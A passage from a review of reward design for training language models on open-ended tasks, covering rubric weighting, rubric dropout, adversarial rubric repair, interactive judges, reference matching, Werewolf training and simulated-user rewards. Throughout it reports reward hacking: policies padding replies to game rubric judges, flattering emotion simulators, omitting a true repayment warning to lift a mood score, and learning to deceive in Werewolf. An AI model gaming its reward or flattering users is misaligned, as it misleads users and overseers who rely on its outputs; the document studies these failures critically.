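Mahmoud and colleagues trace much of the problem to what the rubrics reward. They sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 medical prompts and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms, a disclaimer or a format. Only 8.6% rewarded avoiding something bad, such as a false statement. This imbalance is natural, because an expert can list facts that belong in an answer but can't list every way an answer can be misleading, bloated or subtly wrong.

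Such weights favour long replies because an extra sentence may earn credit for content and almost never loses credit already earned. With these rubrics, meeting another tenth of the presence criteria by weight adds 0.090 to the reward, while failing every absence criterion subtracts at most 0.086. A policy that can't predict which facts the rubric contains therefore scores best by mentioning everything plausible.

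The trained model behaved as this arithmetic predicts. Its average reply grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. It met 42.5% of presence criteria by weight, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of absence criteria, down from 51.6%. For disclaimers, which a model can attach to any answer, the share met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. When the same prompt got a longer reply later in training, that reply tended to meet more presence criteria (a correlation of 0.53) but not more absence criteria (about zero). Replies that met more presence criteria also contained more false claims, but their claims were no more likely to be false, so the model seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims.

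These are correlations, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge, and the weights aren't the whole explanation. With the same medical rubrics, replies became 4.1 times as long under the weak judge and 2.8 times as long under the strong one, so a lenient judge encourages length too. A direct test would be to train one model on the original rubrics and another on rubrics that give more weight to errors and padding.

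### Hiding part of the rubric

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, propose a remedy that takes one line of code. Each time a prompt comes up in training, the reward leaves out a new random selection of 30% to 50% of its criteria, always keeping at least three. All attempts at the prompt in that step are scored on the same reduced rubric, because otherwise GRPO would be comparing scores based on different criteria.

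Dropping criteria doesn't change which replies do better on average, but it makes narrow advantages less reliable. Suppose two replies each lead their group by 1 point, one because of a single criterion and the other because of ten criteria worth 0.1 each. If each criterion has an even chance of staying, both have an average lead of 0.5. But the first reply's lead is either 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5, while the second's has a standard deviation of only 0.16. Broad improvements therefore give a steadier signal than a trick aimed at one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition, not a proven mechanism.

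They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's replies to prompts from two other collections, HealthBench-Hard and ResearchQA. Sonnet costs 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, which makes it too expensive to grade every rollout. The table gives Sonnet's scores for the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, at their peak and averaged over steps 400 to 600.

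| Criteria dropped | Medical, peak | Medical, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout raised the late score by up to 2 points in medicine and 7 in science. At least one of the two dropout rates beat ordinary training in each field and at each model size. The better rate varied, and the smallest model gained nothing in medicine from the higher rate. Each setting had a single training run.

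Dropout barely changed the peaks and mainly slowed the decline after them. In science, the model trained with 50% dropout still lost 16 points after its peak, compared with 22 without dropout. A trainer who could use the stronger judge and stopped at the peak would have done better without dropout (67.5) than by continuing to train with it (57.4), so dropout is most useful when nobody knows where the peak is.

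Near-duplicate criteria weaken independent dropout, because when one is dropped the other still rewards the same trick. If two copies each have a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. A second version, which groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group together, did better than independent dropout in both fields and at every size. A method that gives extra weight to the criteria on which attempts differ most scored 27.0 in medicine, below ordinary training. Those may be the criteria that the policy is learning to game.

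Selecting criteria from a rubric cannot add one that nobody wrote. The stronger judge in these tests also used rubrics, so the results show that dropout reduces false credit but don't show that people would prefer the replies.

### Attacking the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, RubricArmor, that looks for a rubric's missing criteria before the policy can exploit them. It starts with a rubric written by a language model. An attacker, also a language model, writes a reply that meets every criterion but has a serious flaw. For example, if the rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only for "Paris", a reply that places Paris in Asia gets full marks. A separate judge confirms that the flaw is real and that it makes the reply much worse. A repair model then changes the rubric, and the system accepts the change only if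 the bad reply now loses marks and a reviewer finds the other criteria intact. The process stops after seven rounds, or earlier if three in a row bring no accepted change.

The team tested the rubrics on pairs of replies where the better one was already known. Rubrics written in a single attempt picked the better reply 70.1% of the time, averaged over nine sets of pairs. The best earlier method reached 74.0% and RubricArmor 77.1%. Describing possible flaws without writing a bad reply yielded only 71.7%. Longer rubrics don't explain the gain, since the average rose only from 4.4 criteria to 4.7 on one group of tests.

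The team then trained three small models on 2,000 real user queries. RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons with other ways of writing rubrics. Length accounts for part of the improvement over the untrained models. For Qwen2.5-7B, the ordinary win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose by 11.9 points, but the length-adjusted win rate rose by only 4.7. RocketEval, the best earlier method on the adjusted measure, gained 3.5 points and kept about the same share of its ordinary gain after the adjustment. Yang and colleagues call RubricArmor's lead on the adjusted scores indirect evidence that it reduces reward hacking. But they didn't track a trusted measure of quality through a long training run, and the judges in training and testing came from the same OpenAI family.

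An attacker can also work during training. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed rubric with a critic, a language model that reads each reply and names its most likely flaw, such as a false date in a biography or an input that would break a program. An outside checker tests only that claim. The critic earns the reward if the flaw is real, and the policy earns it otherwise. Both keep learning, so the critic can find new weaknesses as the policy changes.

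RLAC made short biographies more accurate and programs more often correct. It did better than checking every criterion or using a learned reward model, and a critic that kept training worked better than a fixed one. Checking one criterion per reply also takes much less computation than checking two dozen. But the method depends on the checker judging the critic's claim correctly, and for those tasks the checker could consult reference material or run the program. In Ruth's case, a critic could usefully claim that the reply gets the repayment period wrong, because the checker can look it up in the contract. If the critic claimed that the reply was tactless, the checker would need a judge again.

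### Judging a web page by using it

A more direct way to stop a judge from rewarding appearances is to show it what the work does. The Qwen Team tried this with web pages in *The Verification Horizon*. The team's first judge was static. It scored the code and screenshots of each page against an average of 26 criteria, covering areas such as functions, content, appearance and layout.

That judge ranked eight models much as people did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.91. But when comparing two individual pages, it agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time, and the version whose overall ranking was closer to people's agreed less often. This matters for training because GRPO learns from the differences between individual attempts, and averages over hundreds of tasks can hide many errors in judging them.

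The second judge operates the page. A planner reads a description of the page and lists all the actions in advance, such as clicking a button, filling in a form or opening a menu. A program carries them out in a real browser and records what happens. The judge then scores the recording and the code against the rubric. Planning all the actions at once takes less compute than letting an agent choose each step, but the planner can't react to an unexpected result.

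When the Qwen Team trained on the static judge's scores, the policy raised its score by writing longer and longer styling and program code. With the interactive judge, code length stayed stable and test scores were higher, probably because extra code can make a page look more complete to a judge reading it but can't make a broken button work. The interactive judge still reads the code, so a policy could still exploit it this way.

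In another experiment, the team had a model make four attempts at each task, kept those the interactive judge preferred, and trained the model to imitate them. Its score in a test with human raters rose from 78 to 84. The team doesn't report the same experiment with the static judge, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from letting the judge use the page.

In a conversation, the nearest equivalent to testing buttons is to test what someone can do after reading the reply. If the reply explains how to install a program, an agent can follow the steps and see whether the program runs. For Ruth's contract, a second model could read the reply without seeing the contract and then answer questions prepared by a lawyer, such as what she would owe if she left after 18 months (£3,000) or after 30 (nothing). A reply that misstates the clause will lead to wrong answers, however many topics it covers.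 Limiting how much the second model may read would also penalize padding.

None of these studies tested such a reader model, and a policy might learn to write for the model instead of for Ruth. The test also covers only the parts of her conversation that have a known answer. Her next message is behavioural evidence too, since asking the same question again suggests that the reply failed. But a policy could reduce repeated questions either by explaining better or by sounding so certain that she stops asking.

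## Can an open-ended task be rebuilt so that it has a checkable answer?

Ruth's request for advice has no answer key, but a lawyer can write questions about her contract that have one. Several research teams have used the same idea to produce rewards. They replace an open-ended task with a related one that is easier to mark. They hope a model can succeed at the new task only by getting better at the original one, but it may find another way to succeed.

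### Choosing the better of two replies

Zhang and colleagues start from existing preference data, in which each prompt comes with two replies and a record of which one is better. They show the model the prompt and the two replies, with the replies in random order, let it reason, and reward it for naming the better reply, A or B. A program checks only the letter. In Ruth's case, the model would choose between two drafts of her email instead of writing one.

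A model that can tell a good draft from a bad one may use that ability when it writes. But it can pick the right draft for a bad reason. If longer drafts usually win in the data, for example, it can often be right by always choosing the longer one. It can also guess and be right half the time, though random errors do less harm than a bias the policy can learn.

Choosing well is also a different skill from writing well. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model only on these choices, its replies became very short. They fixed this by adding about 1,000 ordinary prompts and scoring the replies with a reward model. So their method still partly depends on the kind of scorer it was meant to replace.

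The table gives average scores over seven tests of chat, creative writing and instruction following. The first two models were already trained to reason before replying, and the third was not.

| Model | Before training | Reward model only | Choices plus some reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 32.66 | 37.47 | 40.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 28.95 | 28.99 | 31.29 |
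| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 35.39 | 37.92 | 38.42 |

The largest gain over the reward model was 3.29 points, but nearly half of it came from one test, AlpacaEval 2, and the two methods mostly used different prompts. When both used the same prompts, the gain was 1.75 points. The preference data alone can't explain the result, because direct preference optimization, a standard method that makes preferred replies more probable and rejected ones less so, reached only 33.77 with the same pairs. Longer replies don't explain it either, since both methods' replies were similar in length. A cleaner test would keep the 1,000 reward-model prompts and remove the choices.

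### Matching the content of a good answer

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, have the model write a full reply and compare it with reference replies. Their method is called RLVRR. For each prompt, a language model lists the key points that a reply must address, then picks out short keywords from the reference that express each point. During training, a program searches the policy's reply for those keywords and computes a score for each key point:

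score = length of the longest common subsequence / length of the longer keyword list

The longest common subsequence is the longest series of keywords that appears in the same order in both texts. The program averages the scores over all key points. Small Python functions that check style, such as length and formatting, supply the other half of the reward.

Suppose the reference for Ruth's contract reads "If you leave within two years, you must repay £3,000", with the keywords "two years", "repay" and "£3,000".

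| Reply | Keywords found, in order | Score |
|---|---|---|
| If you leave within two years, you must repay £3,000. | two years, repay, £3,000 | 3/3 = 1 |
| You must repay £3,000 if you leave within two years. | repay, £3,000, two years | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| The first reply, written twice | the same three, twice | 3/6 = 0.5 |
| If you leave within two years, you need not repay the £3,000. | two years, repay, £3,000 | 3/3 = 1 |

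The formula correctly penalizes repetition, but it also gives a false reply full marks and a true one only two thirds. Jiang and colleagues make true replies less likely to be marked down by using three references and taking the best match for each key point. More references don't stop false replies from scoring well, because the program doesn't account for the word "not".

The exact formula matters a lot. When Jiang and colleagues instead rewarded the share of keywords that appeared anywhere in the reply, the model wrote extremely long replies to include more of them. Its average score on five open-ended tests was 17.8, far below the full method's 31.1 and slightly below the 18.1 from training without a content reward.

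Trained with the full RLVRR method, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored higher than it did with a reward model (28.8) or a rubric judge (28.3). It also beat a model trained to imitate 100,000 reference replies by 0.6 points, although RLVRR used only 10,000 prompts. For a larger model, the lead over imitation was 1.3 points. The method's small computing overhead is a stronger argument for it than these narrow leads. Computing the reward added 0.7% to the time per training step, compared with 8.3% for the reward model.

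RLVRR also combines well with ordinary RLVR. Training on half maths and half open-ended prompts gave the same maths score as training on maths alone (51.9) and a higher score on the open-ended tests (30.7 compared with 22.6).

Most of the five open-ended tests use a language model as a judge, and none of the averages measures whether the trained model makes more false statements. The references also limit what the policy can learn, because they came from GPT-4o-mini and a reply gets no reward for making a better point than GPT-4o-mini did.

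### Comparing meaning with a reference

A language model can detect the "not" that a keyword search misses. Su, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, use one as a *generative verifier*, which compares a free-text answer with a reference and gives a probability that the answer is correct. They found that strong models agree closely with people about whether an answer is correct when the models have a reference. Fixed rules were less reliable and could give worse results as the amount of free-form training data grew.

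A 7-billion-parameter policy trained with a verifier of the same size beat Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model ten times larger, by 8.6%. This shows that the training worked, but a comparison with a general-purpose model doesn't show how much of the gain came from the verifier.

According to Jiang and colleagues, earlier experiments with verifiers of this kind used reference answers of about ten words. The approach suits answers this short because the many ways to write "£3,000 if she leaves within two years" all mean the same thing, whereas two good replies to Ruth's whole question could mean quite different things. Because the verifier is a language model, a policy may also find wording that fools it, as happened with the judge that rewarded "Thought Process:".

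### Predicting what a person said next

The reference can also be something a person said. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) trained a small Qwen model to continue everyday human-written conversations and compared two ways of using the real next line.

In the first, the model writes its own line, and a judge scores how similar its meaning is to the real line's and how much of the real line's information it includes. In the second, training raises the probability that the model gives to the person's exact words, rather than scoring a line the model writes. If the model thinks before replying, training rewards thoughts that make those words more probable.

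Two annotators then compared each model's replies with the real ones, without knowing which was which, and chose the more natural and appropriate reply. The log-probabilities in the table are negative, so a value closer to zero means the model gave the real replies a higher probability.

| Training | Log-probability of the real replies | Chosen over the real reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
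| Imitation of the real replies | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Probability reward, with thinking | −1.24 | 49.75% |
| Judge, without thinking | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge, with thinking | −10.2 | 0% |

The judge's scores rose throughout training, reaching about 1.4 out of 2 for the model without thinking and 1.8 for the model with it, but neither model won any comparisons. Their replies had become long and over-accommodating, with needless affirmations and side details. The judge gave credit for including information from the real line, so the models could raise their scores by adding more, much as they could with rubrics that mostly reward mentioning things.

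The annotators' choices are better evidence than the lower log-probabilities that the replies got worse, since a model could write well in a style that nobody in the data used and still get low log-probabilities. The study used only one 3-billion-parameter model, which also served as the judge, and only 100 samples in the human comparison. The gap between 47.25% and 49.75% could easily be chance, but the gap between 36.5% and 0% is much too large for that.

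A probability reward is harder to exploit because the person's words are fixed. The probabilities of all possible replies must also add up to one, so a model can't make every reply more likely at once. But a likely reply may not be a good one. If Ruth told a colleague about her job offer, the most likely reply would probably be "Congratulations!", which wouldn't help her decide. Training an adviser this way would require transcripts of good advisers, and choosing them would require judging advice, which was the original problem.

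### Games with a winner

When a conversation takes place inside a game, a program can check who won without reading what the players said. In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the game Werewolf. A few players are secretly werewolves and know who the other werewolves are. The rest are villagers, who try to identify the werewolves. After each round, everyone votes to eliminate one player. The werewolves win if there are at least as many werewolves as villagers at the end.

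One model plays every role. Players on the winning side get a reward of 1 and the losers get 0, with a 25% reduction for anyone eliminated early. The villagers start with almost no information, so a player should need to persuade others and notice lies to win.

The trained model won about 72% of its games as the werewolves, up from about 55%. Werewolves who survived to the end had concealed their identity in 59% of cases, compared with 35% for those eliminated. Villagers who survived had recognized deception in 51% of cases, compared with 34% for those eliminated. These are correlations, but they suggest that the reward favours lying well as much as reasoning well. A model that has learned to talk people out of justified suspicions may not be a good adviser for Ruth.

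A player can also win without saying anything sensible, because one side always wins and gets the full reward, even if the whole game is nonsense. Jiang and colleagues report that severe reward hacking easily made training fail unless they took precautions. They first trained the model to imitate games between human experts. During reinforcement learning, GPT-5 checked whether each turn was natural, showed some reasoning and followed the format, and turns that failed received no reward. They also stopped training when the hacking became severe. The program still decided who had won, but the method relied on GPT-5 as a judge to keep the conversation meaningful.

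The same loopholes exist in any game where a group must identify a hidden player. In a group of six, a random vote is right one time in six. If one model plays every role, it might also learn to spot its own verbal habits instead of reasoning about what the other players said. Games against people or unrelated models would help reveal this.

Jiang and colleagues also trained a model on SOTOPIA, a set of role-played conversations in which two characters have private and often conflicting goals. The conversations have no winner, so GPT-5 scored each character on seven criteria, including goal completion and believability. In tests also judged by GPT-5, the trained model did better than the original on most of these criteria, and better still on others not used in training, such as willingness to compromise.

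Such a score can miss whether an agent would keep its promises. In one of their examples, Alex wants fried chicken and Sam wants to eat healthily, so Alex suggests fried chicken tonight and promises a salad bar tomorrow. Jiang and colleagues count this as a social skill, "strategic commitment", but the simulation ends before tomorrow, so Alex never has to keep the promise.

### Rewarding a critique for its effect

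Sui and Hooi (2026), in *Conversation for Non-verifiable Learning*, reward criticism that helps someone else improve a draft. Their method, CoNL, uses several copies of one model, four in the main experiments, each told to take a different approach. For each question, the copies

1. write their own answers;
2. compare the answers in pairs and write critiques of them;
3. revise their own answers in response to the critiques;
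4. compare the revised answers.

A statistical formula turns the comparisons into a score for each answer before and after revision. The reward for a critic is

reward = sum of max(0, score after − score before)

over all the answers it criticized. In one example, a critic pointed out a counting error, the author fixed it, and the score rose from 0.43 to 0.71, so the critic earned 0.28. Another critic wrongly attacked a correct proof, whose score went from 0.82 to 0.80, and earned nothing.

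The copies also earn rewards for the quality of their own answers, as scored by the group, and for agreeing with the majority in the final comparisons. They earn nothing for the first comparisons, because a copy could otherwise give an answer an unfairly low mark, criticize it, and earn a reward when the answer's score recovered.

The critic can also gain from random changes in the scores, because its reward can't go below zero. If a score is equally likely to go up or down by 0.1, a useless critique earns 0.05 on average. An answer that was unlucky in the first comparisons will also tend to score higher later, whatever the critic wrote. Sui and Hooi reply that authors can defend a sound answer against a bad critique and the other copies will see the defence. That protects against wrong critiques, but not against empty ones attached to answers that would have improved anyway. Having some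 authors revise without seeing a critique would show how much the critiques contribute.

The method raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on DeepMath, a set of hard maths problems, from 70.5% to 87.1%. Accuracy reached 83.5% without the reward for critiques, and 78.8% in a version that used the same conversations but rewarded agreement with the majority's answer. The trained model's discussions corrected 82.4% of wrong answers on DeepMath and made 3.1% of right answers wrong. On the harder problems of AIME 2025, those figures were 41.2% and 9.4%.

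Sui and Hooi never used the answer keys as rewards, so these results are a fair check on the group's judgment. But they designed the method for tasks such as creative writing and dialogue, and tested it only on maths, science and programming, where a critic can often point to an error that everyone can confirm. The method also needs a starting model whose judgments already tend to favour better answers. That was true in maths, but if all four copies prefer longer emails, they will reward one another for making Ruth's email longer.

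### A signal from outside the model

A physical measurement avoids this kind of shared bias. Lobandi, Chileshe and colleagues (2026), in *BEARING*, study conversations between several people in a room, where a model has to work out from video and sound who is speaking and to whom. A set of microphones measures the direction of the voice. The model names a speaker and gives a confidence c between 0 and 1, and its reward for that part of the answer is

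reward = s − (c − s)²

Here s is 1 if the named person's seat is within 25 degrees of the measured direction, and 0 otherwise. A matching answer given with a confidence of 0.9 earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. An answer that doesn't match earns −0.81 at the same confidence, but only −0.04 at a confidence of 0.2. The model therefore does best by answering correctly and reporting low confidence when it is unsure.

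Lobandi and colleagues compared this reward with the model's own rating of its answers by AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect score gives 1. The direction reward reached 0.79 and the model's own rating 0.57. During training, the model soon rated nearly all its answers as correct, which left it little to learn from.

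Training with the direction reward raised the share of correctly named speakers from 51.5% to 64.5%, compared with 59.9% for training with self-ratings. Results varied across the three runs, and self-rating did better in one of them. In a fairer comparison, where neither method trained the part of the answer that names the addressee, self-rating reached only 50.7%.

Nothing the model writes can change what the microphones recorded, but they measure very little of the conversation. The researchers also marked the measured direction on the video frames, so the model could earn the reward by learning to read the marker. On recordings of meetings, simply naming the person sitting nearest to the measured direction was right about 80% of the time.

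The model also learned nothing from the direction reward about who was being addressed, and after training it answered "the group" at least 93% of the time. Lobandi and colleagues improved this by adding a second reward from a classifier trained on human labels, because telling one listener from the whole group depends largely on the words. A microphone array also can't measure the quality of a reply, which depends even more on the words.

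### Testing the link to the original task

A reliable check on a rebuilt task shows that the model has learned that task, but showing that it has also improved at the original one takes a separate experiment. In Zhang and colleagues' first attempt, for example, the model learned to choose between replies, but its own replies became too short.

Gandhi and colleagues tested the link most directly, by having people read the replies, while the other experiments on open-ended replies relied mainly on model judges. The reward that failed scored replies on their similarity to what a person really said, which had seemed a reasonable measure of how natural a reply was.

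To test the multiple-choice method on Ruth's email, researchers would need people to compare emails the model wrote before and after training, without knowing which were which. The researchers would have to repeat the comparison as training continued, because early gains may not last.

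## Can a simulated user supply the reward?

A trainer can return a language model that plays Ruth to turn 6 and give it a different question as often as needed, which isn't possible with Ruth herself. Such a *simulated user* is also much cheaper than a human participant. Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, estimate that 64 conversations on each of 1,000 tasks would cost about $1,100 with Gemma-31B, an open model, as the user. At the roughly $8.70 per conversation that Akbulut and colleagues paid their participants, those 64,000 conversations would cost about $557,000.

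In some training systems, the simulated user only writes the person's messages, and a program checks the result. In others, the simulated user also reports how the person feels, and that report becomes the reward.

### An emotion score as the reward

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese technology company Tencent trained a model to give emotional support by rewarding it for improving a simulated person's mood. They describe the method in *RLVER*, which stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards. The simulator comes from SAGE, a system for testing chatbots that Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) built at Tencent and described in *Sentient Agent as a Judge*.

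A language model writes each simulated user in advance. The description has four parts:

- a **persona**, with a name, age, job, hobbies and way of speaking;
- a **background**, which covers what happened, who is in conflict and what the person has tried, and lists the kinds of reply that will raise or lower the person's mood;
- a **goal**, which in the main scenarios is a heart-to-heart talk;
- a **hidden intention**, which is what the person really wants from the talk but must not say outright.

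There are eight hidden intentions. In half of the 500 training scenarios, the character wants emotional support, such as attentive listening, empathy or sincere praise. In the other half, the character wants advice, an analysis of the problem or help with self-reflection.

The character's mood is a number from 0 to 100. After each reply from the policy, the simulator answers a fixed list of questions about what the reply is meant to express, whether it fits the hidden intention, and what the character thinks and feels about it. The simulator then raises or lowers the score by up to 10 points and writes the character's next message in a matching tone. At 100 the character says thank you and goodbye, and at 0 the conversation ends in failure. Otherwise the conversation continues for at most ten turns. The reward for the whole conversation is the final score divided by 100.

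Suppose a simulated user, Ruth, starts with a score of 50, and her hidden intention is to hear that it's reasonable to want to leave her manager. Four replies change her score by +6, +8, −5 and +9, so she ends at 68 and the policy receives a reward of 0.68. If the third reply warned her that she might have to repay £3,000, leaving it out could have raised the reward to 0.73.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, and tested it on 100 new scenarios with the same eight hidden intentions. Training with PPO and a step of private reasoning before each reply raised its average score from 13.3 to 79.2. The share of conversations that reached 100 rose from 2% to 42%, and the share that ended below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. GRPO with the same reasoning step reached 72.0. Without the reasoning step, PPO scored 61.7 and GRPO scored 68.3.

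### What "verifiable" means here

Wang and colleagues call the scores verifiable because the simulator follows the same steps to derive each change from the persona, the conversation and the goal. They argue that this avoids the reward hacking that affects learned reward models.

In mathematics, a verifier compares the answer with a fact that doesn't depend on the verifier. There is no such fact to compare the simulated Ruth's 68 with, because nobody had her feelings. A fixed procedure can at most give the same conversation the same score each time, and that score can still be wrong. Repeatable errors are more dangerous for training than random ones, because a policy can learn to exploit them.

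The scoring prompt covers how well a reply fits the character's wishes, but not whether the reply is true. In 66 of the 500 training scenarios, or about one in eight, the character feels blameless and wants the chatbot to agree. Pointing out the character's share of the blame will probably lose the policy points there, even if the background shows that the character was partly at fault. Another 66 characters want a critical analysis of what went wrong, so the reward doesn't favour agreement in every scenario.

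The test has a similar problem. By default, DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and evaluation. The test scenarios were new, so the policy can't have memorized them. But if DeepSeek-V3 responds too favorably to a certain kind of reply, training rewards the policy for giving such replies, and the resulting gain on the test looks like progress. Mahmoud and colleagues' weak rubric judge hid a decline in the same way.

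This simulator may give high rewards too easily. Wang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 to label the strategies in the policy's replies throughout training. Praise and deep empathy became much more common, while advice and problem analysis stayed rare, even though half of the characters secretly wanted advice, analysis or help with self-reflection. One possible reason is that, according to the paper, the simulator "may respond positively to general encouragement or support" even when a reply misses the character's goal. It's also possible that people who want advice respond well to empathy first. Only tests with people could show which explanation is right.

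### The evidence for the emotion score

The main support for the emotion scores is their correlation with the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire used particularly in counselling to assess qualities of a relationship such as empathy, respect and sincerity. Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.82.

However, DeepSeek-V3 completed the questionnaire in place of a client. During each conversation, the simulated user writes down its character's inner thoughts. DeepSeek-V3 wrote those thoughts, set the scores, and judged how well the thoughts matched 12 statements from the inventory. The correlation therefore mostly shows that its scores are consistent with the thoughts it wrote. That rules out arbitrary scores, but it isn't evidence about people. Zhang and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.79 with measures of empathy in individual utterances. Those measures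 apply to the text of a conversation, which may not reflect how a real user would feel afterwards.

Zhang and colleagues also compare their ranking of chatbots with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between replies from two models. For the eleven models they list, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.7, which is too high to support their conclusion that social skill is "orthogonal" (unrelated) to general helpfulness. The correlation is some evidence that the simulator's judgments don't differ greatly from human preferences, though more capable models might do well on both lists for unrelated reasons.

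Wang and colleagues offer further evidence from everyday chat, which the policy hadn't trained on. The simulated users either want to talk about their interests or wait for the chatbot to lead. The table compares the policy with five leading models of the time.

| Model | Emotional support | Everyday chat |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 13.3 | 37.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training | 79.2 | 62.1 |
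| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.4 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4o | 79.9 | 80.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 68.2 | 77.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.1 | 64.7 |
| o3 | 62.7 | 83.0 |

The gain in everyday chat shows that the small model learned more than how to handle one set of topics. But after training, it beats three of the five larger models at emotional support and none at everyday chat. The larger models hadn't trained against this simulator, so the emotional support scores probably overstate how well the small model compares with them.

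Another check uses a stricter simulated user, which reveals less about itself and expects replies to address its hidden intention. It reacted well to 33.1% of a sample of replies, compared with 52.4% for the ordinary version. The best policy scored 59.6 with the strict user, about 20 points lower than with the ordinary one. Both users are DeepSeek models with different instructions, so they may share many weaknesses.

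Training against the strict user gave worse results on both tests. The resulting policy scored 66.4 with the ordinary user and 44.7 with the strict one. Without the reasoning step, its score with the ordinary user was only 19.8, not far above where it started. Wang and colleagues suggest that a weak model so rarely pleases a strict user that it gets little useful feedback. A trainer therefore can't simply make the simulator as demanding as possible from the start.

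Two other results count in RLVER's favour. Training changed the model's scores in mathematics, programming and instruction following by less than two points, and the higher emotion scores don't seem to come from longer replies, which were the main symptom of reward hacking with rubrics. But a model can flatter without writing longer replies, and the trained model didn't talk with a person in any of these tests.

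### A simulated customer and a database

τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, leaves the scoring to a program. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, describe how it works. A language model plays a customer with private instructions, such as returning one item from an order and changing another. The agent talks to the customer, looks things up in a database, changes records with a set of tools and has to follow the company's policies. At the end, the program makes two checks. The database must be in exactly the expected state, and the agent's messages must contain any information that the customer was supposed to receive. The agent gets 1 if both checks succeed and 0 otherwise. There are 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

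An agent can't earn this reward by flattering the simulated customer, because the customer doesn't score the agent. But the customer's messages still determine what information the agent gets and when, and therefore which skills it needs. The same arrangement can be used for training. Jain and Sandhu cite MUA-RL, a 2025 method that trains agents through conversations with a simulated user.

### People in the simulator's place

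In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people took over the customer's role from the simulator. They received the same instructions as the simulator and talked to the same agent, which ran on GPT-5.2. Three people attempted each of the 165 tasks and filled in a survey afterwards. The researchers then ran the tasks with 31 language models as the customer.

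They compare people and simulators on many small habits. For each one, they calculate

likeness = 100 × 2 × (smaller value) / (sum of the two values)

For example, 15.3% of people's messages contained polite wording, compared with 49.0% of GPT-4o's. The likeness is 100 × 2 × 15.3 / 64.3, or about 48. Averaging such figures gives a score for each of four kinds of behaviour. A fifth score measures whether the agent succeeds as often with the simulator as with people, on both easy and hard tasks, and a sixth measures whether the survey answers agree. The overall index is the average of all six.

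DeepSeek-V3.1, a later version of the model that simulated RLVER's users, had the highest index of the 31. The human figures come from comparing separate groups of participants with one another.

| | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| Sharing of information | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Asking for clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 |
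| Survey ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| **Overall index** | **92.7** | **76.0** |

Simulated customers were generally easier to serve. About 29% of people's messages were very short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. Simulators tended to supply names, email addresses and order numbers at once, while a person might write only that she needs help with a return. When something went wrong, people were more likely to complain, and simulators often politely tried another approach. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

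Using a more capable model didn't reliably help, except within OpenAI's GPT series. Describing the differences in the prompt didn't reliably help either. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a persona based on their findings, some of its habits became more human, but its index on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

The survey ratings matter most for a system like RLVER, which uses the simulated user's opinion as the reward. Zhou and colleagues looked closely at GPT-5.1, whose agreement with people's ratings was about average. It rated the agent's human-likeness higher than people did by 55% of the scale, and its overall score by 18%, but rated task completion slightly lower. If people find an agent robotic but the simulated user already rates it as natural, training on the simulated user's ratings does little to change how the agent sounds.

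The database check had a different weakness. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed it to be successful. They judged 33% of the conversations that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful, and the other 67% to be fully successful. If both figures use the same definition of success, passing the check made almost no difference to the customer's opinion. Ratings of efficiency and other qualities were also nearly the same for passes and failures.

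This doesn't show that the check is wrong, because a customer can't see the database and may leave happy after the agent has changed the wrong order. A correct refusal can pass the check and annoy the customer. Later audits also found that some τ-bench tasks are faulty. The safest conclusion is that the program and the customer measure different things, so a trainer who wants correct outcomes and satisfied customers would have to reward both.

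The participants were also paid to act as customers, and someone pretending to need a flight may be more patient than a stranded traveller. The difference between real customers and simulators could therefore be larger than the measured one.

### Different people, different results

Seshadri and colleagues had already compared simulators with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, using 18 retail tasks and GPT-4o as the agent. They first showed that the choice of simulator affects the agent's success rate, which on all 115 retail tasks was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

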